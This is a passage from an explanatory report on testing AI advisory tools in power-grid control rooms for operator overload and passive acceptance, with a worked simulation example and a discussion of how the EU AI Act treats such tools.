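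Shifting work between operators and software as the workload changes could address both causes of passivity. Operators could do more themselves on a quiet night and hand over work during a storm. But unusual problems are most likely during a storm, so the software would take over when its advice might be least reliable. When operators took back control, they would have to catch up on everything it had done.

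Changing the level is also a decision that needs attention. An operator who forgets the current setting might wait for the software to switch a line while the software waits for consent. Fixed rules would reduce this risk. For example, the software might always need consent for an action that cuts off customers but never for a small voltage correction. Mussi and colleagues present the levels as possible designs and do not compare how well people perform at each one.

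### Engagement can make overload worse

The main objection to all these measures is that an overloaded operator has no attention to spare for them. Miller concedes that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental load and recommends it for infrequent, important decisions when people have time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) makes the same point and lists critical infrastructure as a suitable field. Control room operators make some decisions of that kind, but also many that are frequent or urgent.

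In the earlier example, six AI tools produced 12 results an hour and took 42 minutes of the operator's time. Recording a one-minute judgement before each result would raise the total to 54 minutes. If exploring evidence increased reading time by the same proportion as in Benk and Miller's experiment, reading alone would rise from 36 minutes to the whole hour. The exact increase for a power grid can't be predicted from word puzzles, and Le and colleagues found almost no increase with house prices, but even a small increase per result adds up over 12 results an hour.

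Professionals may respond by abandoning the tool. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a study of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two of them, the radiologists stopped using the AI because they found it too demanding to reconcile its advice with their own judgement. Operators who can't abandon a tool might instead treat the required step as a formality, for example by entering the same preferred action every time, so the log would record independent judgements they hadn't made.

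The paper on abstention suggests that an AI could reduce this burden by sometimes giving no advice. A control room could likewise require operators to make an independent judgement only when an error would be serious, when forecasts disagree or when the proposed plan is unusual. This would save their attention for difficult cases, but it relies on the software to recognise them. Also requiring a judgement on a few randomly chosen routine cases would help reveal difficult ones the software has missed.

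The timing of the work matters as well as the total amount. Suppose an operator spends 15 extra minutes studying a plan during a quiet evening, and this saves 10 minutes during an emergency the next day. The total work has increased by 5 minutes, but the operator has more time when it is scarce. This works only if the same operator is on duty both times or passes on what they learned to whoever is on duty during the emergency.

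### An urgent decision and a day-ahead decision

In the earlier example of an overload alarm, the operator has five minutes to choose an action. Johnsen and Park report that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis, so an operator who knows nothing about the situation may already be too late.

An operator who has been following the grid might take one minute to name a preferred action, two to read the AI's recommendation and one to simulate it, which leaves one of the five minutes available. Studying the evidence on three options at three minutes each would take too long, at nine minutes.

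The second decision concerns an overload forecast for tomorrow afternoon. The operator has three hours to choose a plan before it is too late to move a repair. The process takes 25 minutes in total, with five minutes to record an initial judgement, five to set constraints, 12 to examine three options, and three for a final simulation.

| Measure | Five minutes left | Three hours left |
|---|---|---|
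| Evidence for and against options | Show only the strongest objection to the recommended action | Examine the plans that seem most promising |
| Operator's judgement first | A few words, if the operator already knows the situation | A judgement with reasons |
| Constraints | Apply those set earlier | Set them before the search |
| Display of safe limits | Useful if the operator has practised with it | Useful, with the range of forecasts |
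| Questions and mirroring | Save them for a later review | Ask questions during planning; review habits later |
| Adjustable automation | Follow a rule chosen in advance | Let the software calculate while the operator directs it |
| Practice and feedback | Practise beforehand; replay the incident afterwards | Compare the forecast with what happened |

Even with the day-ahead method, eight such problems would take 200 minutes, more than the three hours available, so the operator would have to use a shorter process for the simpler ones.

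The company also needs to decide in advance what happens if the operator hasn't made the urgent decision after five minutes. Software could carry out a pre-approved action unless the operator stops it. That protects the line when the operator is busy elsewhere, but it means silence counts as approval. Such a default is easier to justify for an action operators can quickly reverse than for one that cuts off a town.

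### Should software take over routine decisions?

Control rooms have good reason to fully automate decisions that are frequent, well understood and easy to reverse. An operator who clicks "accept" on the same voltage correction fifty times a day gains little practice and probably catches few errors. Automating that correction would free the operator's attention for problems where human judgement matters.

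The usual objection to automating the easy cases is that operators would lose the practice they need when something unusual happens. The sepsis research raises another concern. Using the records of 6,928 patients, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated that the AI's treatment choices were better overall than the doctors' choices. That advantage fell significantly for patients whose possible treatments varied widely and for those with abnormal signs in several organ systems. If power grids follow the same pattern, automating the easy cases would leave operators with the ones where the AI's advice is least reliable and they most need their own skill.

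Approving recommendations does not give operators practice in making decisions. Suppose a shift includes 20 routine decisions, and approving each takes one minute, or 20 minutes in total. If software handled 18 of them and the operator made the other two by hand in eight minutes each, the operator would spend 16 minutes and get practice. Choosing the two at random would stop people from always picking the easiest. Someone would still need to audit a sample of the automated decisions, preferably outside the busiest hours.

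Operators may learn things from a seemingly routine task that they need for other work. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, propose rating how often people would still use their knowledge after automation, and whether they could still learn from experience. In their fictitious example, a heating and ventilation company automates the analysis of building data, and its engineers then lose the background they need to judge whether the system requirements make sense. Similarly, a grid operator who no longer reads maintenance requests may not realise that a plan depends on a type of repair that often runs late.

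Experienced operators and trainees may therefore need different amounts of automation. Two manual decisions a shift might be enough to maintain an existing skill, but a new operator may need to make most of the 20 by hand before leaving any to the software.

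## How can a control room test for overload and passivity before adding a tool?

A control room can test a new AI tool by having operators work similar simulated shifts with and without it, using all their existing tools in both. The test should include a few wrong recommendations, because a low score on a workload questionnaire could mean either that operators have less to do or that they have stopped checking. European Union law will require human oversight of some control-room AI from December 2027, but it doesn't require companies to measure the combined load of several tools.

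### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Workload ratings | Operators who feel overloaded | Operators who feel comfortable because they have stopped checking |
| Awareness questions | Gaps in what operators know about the grid and expect to happen | Anything the questions don't cover; a question can also prompt operators to look |
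| Eye tracking | Screens that operators never look at, and frequent switching between windows | Whether operators understood what they saw |
| Response times | Queues and slow takeovers | Whether the response was right |
| Acceptance rates | Tools that operators ignore or almost always obey | Whether the accepted advice was right |
| Planted errors | Whether operators catch wrong advice | Why they missed an error; kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

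Acceptance rates are easy to collect, but they don't show whether operators reject the right recommendations. If ten of a tool's 100 recommendations are wrong, an operator who rejects those ten has the same 90% acceptance rate as one who rejects ten good ones. Testers can tell these operators apart by planting errors and checking who catches them. They also need to count rejected good advice, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

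A planted error has to be clearly wrong. Wenskovitch and colleagues found it hard to define a correct answer for grid problems, because operators can usually solve them in more than one way. A plan that relies on a line already out for repair is a better test than one slightly worse than the alternatives.

Awareness questions should be about the grid, such as which line is closest to its limit. They should also be the same with and without the new tool, unlike those in the formaldehyde experiment.

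Body sensors can monitor operators without interrupting them. AI4REALNET has software that estimates a person's cognitive performance and stress from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. But a relaxed operator may be in control or may have lost interest, so a low stress reading is as ambiguous as a low workload rating.

### When low workload is a bad sign

Comparing workload ratings with planted errors removes much of the ambiguity.

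| Workload with the new tool | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | About as many | The tool saves effort and operators still check |
| Falls | Fewer | Operators are approving results passively |
| Rises | About as many, or more | Operators check, but the tool costs them effort |
| Rises | Fewer | Operators are overloaded |

The three GridOptions users who rated their workload at zero could belong in either of the first two rows, because the test contained no bad advice. Viebahn and colleagues suggest that people with such a low workload would probably check the AI more when testing it. That is plausible in a short session about the tool, but less plausible on an ordinary night shift six months later.

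Their charts of each operator's steps could give an earlier warning. The three operators worked almost identically, scoring 99.3 out of 100 for consistency. If one of them later began accepting plans without opening the table of line loadings, a new chart would show the change even if no bad plan had appeared. Testers could find out whether a skipped step matters by planting an error that only that step would reveal.

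### A test of the whole set of tools

A Dutch railway simulation shows why a new tool should be tested together with the existing ones. Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) reports that traffic and network controllers in the simulation received information from automatic train operation. Their workload rose because this information did not fit the functions and procedures of their existing traffic management system. Testing the train automation alone would have missed this problem.

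The main comparison should be between the current set of tools and the same set plus the new one, because a comparison with no tools at all would make almost any addition look useful. Every operator works in both conditions, half starting with the new tool and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The scenarios need to be similar in difficulty but different in detail, and each should appear equally often in both conditions.

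| Part of the test | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | Nothing needs attention for hours, then a small problem develops | Whether operators still notice |
| Normal load | Results arrive at the usual rate, along with phone calls | Whether the tool saves time |
| Peak load | A storm triggers every tool at once | Whether operators start accepting advice unread |
| Conflicting advice | The congestion tool relies on a line that the outage planner wants to take out | Whether operators notice, and how long they need to settle it |
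| Wrong recommendation | A plausible plan uses an outdated repair schedule | Whether operators catch it without a warning |
| Loss of the shared interface | The screen freezes or goes blank | How long operators take to notice and continue with the original applications |

The quiet period has to last well beyond half an hour, when attention to an uneventful display tends to fade. A full eight-hour shift is better because testers can introduce a wrong recommendation in the sixth hour, after a long run of good ones, when operators may have become passive. A two-hour session mostly tests people who are still fresh.

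Too many planted errors would spoil the test. If tools are right 98% of the time and produce 12 results an hour, an eight-hour shift has 96 results and about two errors. Planting ten errors in a shift would provide more data, but operators would soon expect them and check more carefully than they normally do. The company should tell operators that a test may include faulty advice, without saying when.

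The whole test belongs in a simulator, because a planted error on the live grid could cause a real overload. The simulator has to supply every tool with consistent data for a whole shift, which many training simulators cannot do. If eight operators each work two eight-hour shifts, the test takes 128 staff hours, plus the time to prepare the scenarios and analyse the results.

### A worked example

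The figures in this example are invented. A company is considering adding a seventh AI tool, which recommends switching actions, to a control room that has six. Eight operators each work one simulated shift with six tools and one with seven. Every shift contains two wrong recommendations from the existing tools, and the shift with seven tools also contains one from the new tool. The company sets its limits before the test so that nobody can explain away a bad result.

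| Measure (invented figures) | Six tools | Seven tools | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload in quiet hours, out of 100 | 20 | 12 | None |
| Workload at normal load | 45 | 34 | At most 45 |
| Workload at peak load | 70 | 71 | At most 75 |
| Overloads relieved in time | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 | At least 20 |
| Existing tools' errors caught | 13 of 16 | 7 of 16 | At least 12 |
| New tool's errors caught | – | 3 of 8 | At least 6 |
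| Median time to take over after the interface fails | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | At most 5 minutes |

With the tool, operators felt less busy at normal load and relieved more overloads, so a company that measured only workload and routine performance would buy it. But operators also caught far fewer errors, including errors by tools they had used for years, and took twice as long to regain control.

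Six operators each caught one fewer of the existing tools' errors than before, and two caught the same number. If the new tool made no difference, all six changes would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. So the drop is probably not due to chance, but the test doesn't show what caused it.

Interviews suggest that the cause was the green tick the new tool puts beside every plan that passes its own simulation. Operators took the tick as confirmation that the other tools were right too, but the simulation used the same outdated repair schedule as those tools.

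The company decides on a redesign. The developers replace the tick with a list of the inputs that the tools share, and the interface prompts operators for their own judgement when a plan is unusual. The operators then work two more shifts with new scenarios, one with six tools and one with seven. The company can't reuse the first six-tool results, because operators who have learned about planted errors will look harder for them, and a comparison with the old results would make the new version look better than it is.

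In the retest, operators catch 14 of the existing tools' 16 errors when working with six tools and 13 when working with seven. They also catch six of the new tool's eight errors and take over in four minutes. Workload at normal load is 43 with six tools and 40 with seven. The other results stay within their limits, so the company adds the tool.

Workload fell much less than in the first test, probably because some of the original reduction came from skipped checks. If operators had still caught only seven errors, the company should have rejected the tool for real-time use, though it could have tested it separately for day-ahead planning, where people have more time to check. The limits are a matter of judgement. Catching six errors in eight means a quarter get through, which is too many if one bad plan could cause a blackout.

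### Testing with only a few operators

Many control rooms, like TenneT's, have too few operators to form separate test groups. Measuring the same operators with and without a tool helps because differences between them then affect the comparison much less.

Suppose *n* operators work in both conditions. If σ is the standard deviation of scores among operators, and *r* is the correlation between their scores in the two conditions, the standard error of the average difference is:

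σ × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*)

If *n* operators are each tested with and without the tool, the standard error of the mean difference is σ × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of scores in each condition and *r* is the correlation between an operator's two scores. For two separate groups of *n* people, it is σ × √(2/*n*). If *r* is 0.8, eight operators tested twice give a standard error of about 0.22σ, and two separate groups would need 40 people each to be as precise. If *r* is only 0.5, the standard error for the eight operators rises to about 0.35σ, and two separate groups would need 16 people each to match it.

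That gain applies to measures such as workload and response time, but much less to rare mistakes. If eight operators each face one planted error and all catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31%, using a 95% confidence limit. Sixteen catches would lower this to about 17%, but only if the attempts were independent, and two attempts by the same person are not.

Operators also become harder to surprise with each test, so a company could spread planted errors over a year of simulator training instead of using them all in one trial. One error a month for each of eight operators would give 96 observations and show whether they check less after months of good advice.

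*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a similar idea for a control-room assistant at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Evaluators would compare how long incidents take to detect with and without the AI, and follow operators' ratings over time to see whether faster detection also improves their experience. The plan covers only one assistant, but the same records would be useful for a whole set of tools.

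### AI4REALNET's evaluation plan

In 2020, Marot and colleagues wrote that no standard protocol existed for testing AI assistants on power grids. AI4REALNET's plan is a substantial attempt to provide one, with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. According to CORDIS, it is meant to assess technical performance, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and human.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes "perturbation agents", programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well each system recovers. The completed operator trials mostly left out such failures. The plan also covers operators' workload, their trust and long-term effects on people. The summary does not mention comparing an existing set of tools with the same set plus one, or testing operators over a shift long enough for vigilance to fall.

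Evaluators also need to decide beforehand which indicators matter most. If they compared two equally good systems on all 62 indicators at the usual 5% threshold, about three would show a significant difference by chance.

The project does not appear to have published any results with operators from its two validation campaigns in 2026. According to Bessa, the last planned software release is due in March 2027, when the project ends.

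### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which companies may use if they meet certain requirements. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

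Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so a developer could warn operators about it in a manual without making them any better at catching a wrong plan. Testing whether operators catch planted errors would provide much stronger evidence of whether oversight works.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include electricity supply. For AI that is high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

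Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a congestion tool counts as high-risk, a company that introduces it in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while one that introduces the same tool a month later would have to comply. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For tools that aren't high-risk, companies must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, or understanding of AI, taking into account how staff will use it. The 2026 regulation adds that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

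### Which control-room tools are high-risk?

For electricity, an AI system is high-risk if it is a "safety component" in managing or operating the supply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The system must directly protect people or equipment from physical harm, and the company using it must be one that its government has officially identified as critical. The draft gives these examples:

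| Tool | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm, even though an error could affect stability |
| Warnings of likely outages | No | One precaution among several; the operator decides what to do |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
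| Detecting anomalies for an operator to check | No | Only adds to the information behind a decision |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart, because a tool that supports an operator's decision usually gives the operator something to check. A tool like GridOptions is also hard to classify. It advises a person who makes the decision, and automatic protection would still disconnect an overloaded line, which suggests that it is not high-risk. But its purpose is to prevent overloads, and a bad plan could cause one.

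The draft came out in May 2026, before the July regulation changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes tools that only assist users or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger people or property. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be law, but regulators will use them as a starting point. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft covers only classification, and that guidance on how to comply is still to come.

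Hypervision could change how the law treats a tool, because the European Commission would classify several AI systems as a single system when they form part of a larger one and their joint output materially influences a decision. An interface that merges forecasts, alarms and switching advice could therefore be high-risk as a whole, even if some of its parts would be exempt alone.

When tools remain separate, the law may not cover their combined load. If only one of a control room's seven tools were high-risk, Article 14 would require effective oversight of that one, while the same operator also had to monitor the other six. A thorough developer would test oversight under those conditions, but a tool's classification doesn't depend on how many results a person receives.

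### Guidance for other sectors

The draft guidelines exclude AI safety components in nuclear energy production, which other laws cover. The electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still fall under the guidelines. In its guidance, the US nuclear regulator calls for tests in which crews work through realistic scenarios using the complete control-room design. These tests capture the combined load of everything in the room, but the guidance predates current AI tools.

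Rail and civil aviation have their own product laws, so most of the AI Act's duties, including Article 14, do not apply to them directly. Articles 2 and 3 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 instead require lawmakers to take the Act's requirements into account when they write certain detailed aviation rules.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight in air traffic control as part of the controller's continuous work, which can involve predicted flight paths, conflict alerts and recommended solutions at the same time. It warns that oversight may fail because controllers have too much to do, or because the division of responsibility between controller and supervisor is unclear. A test should therefore include both the controller and the supervisor.

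*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how expert instructors assess an AI agent using the simulator course that trainee controllers have to pass. This can show how often the agent makes mistakes, which testers need to know before deciding how many errors to plant. It doesn't measure how well a controller would supervise that agent along with several others.

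Norway's petroleum regulations require companies to follow ISO 11064, an international standard for designing control centres. Johnsen and Park recommend assessing both heavy workload and boredom, including how well people handle surprises when little is happening. They note that ISO 11064 seldom specifies practical techniques for this, so a company could follow the standard and still have to design its own test. They also cite a 2015 British report that found rules requiring human-factors methods permanently affected companies' willingness to consider the people who use their systems.
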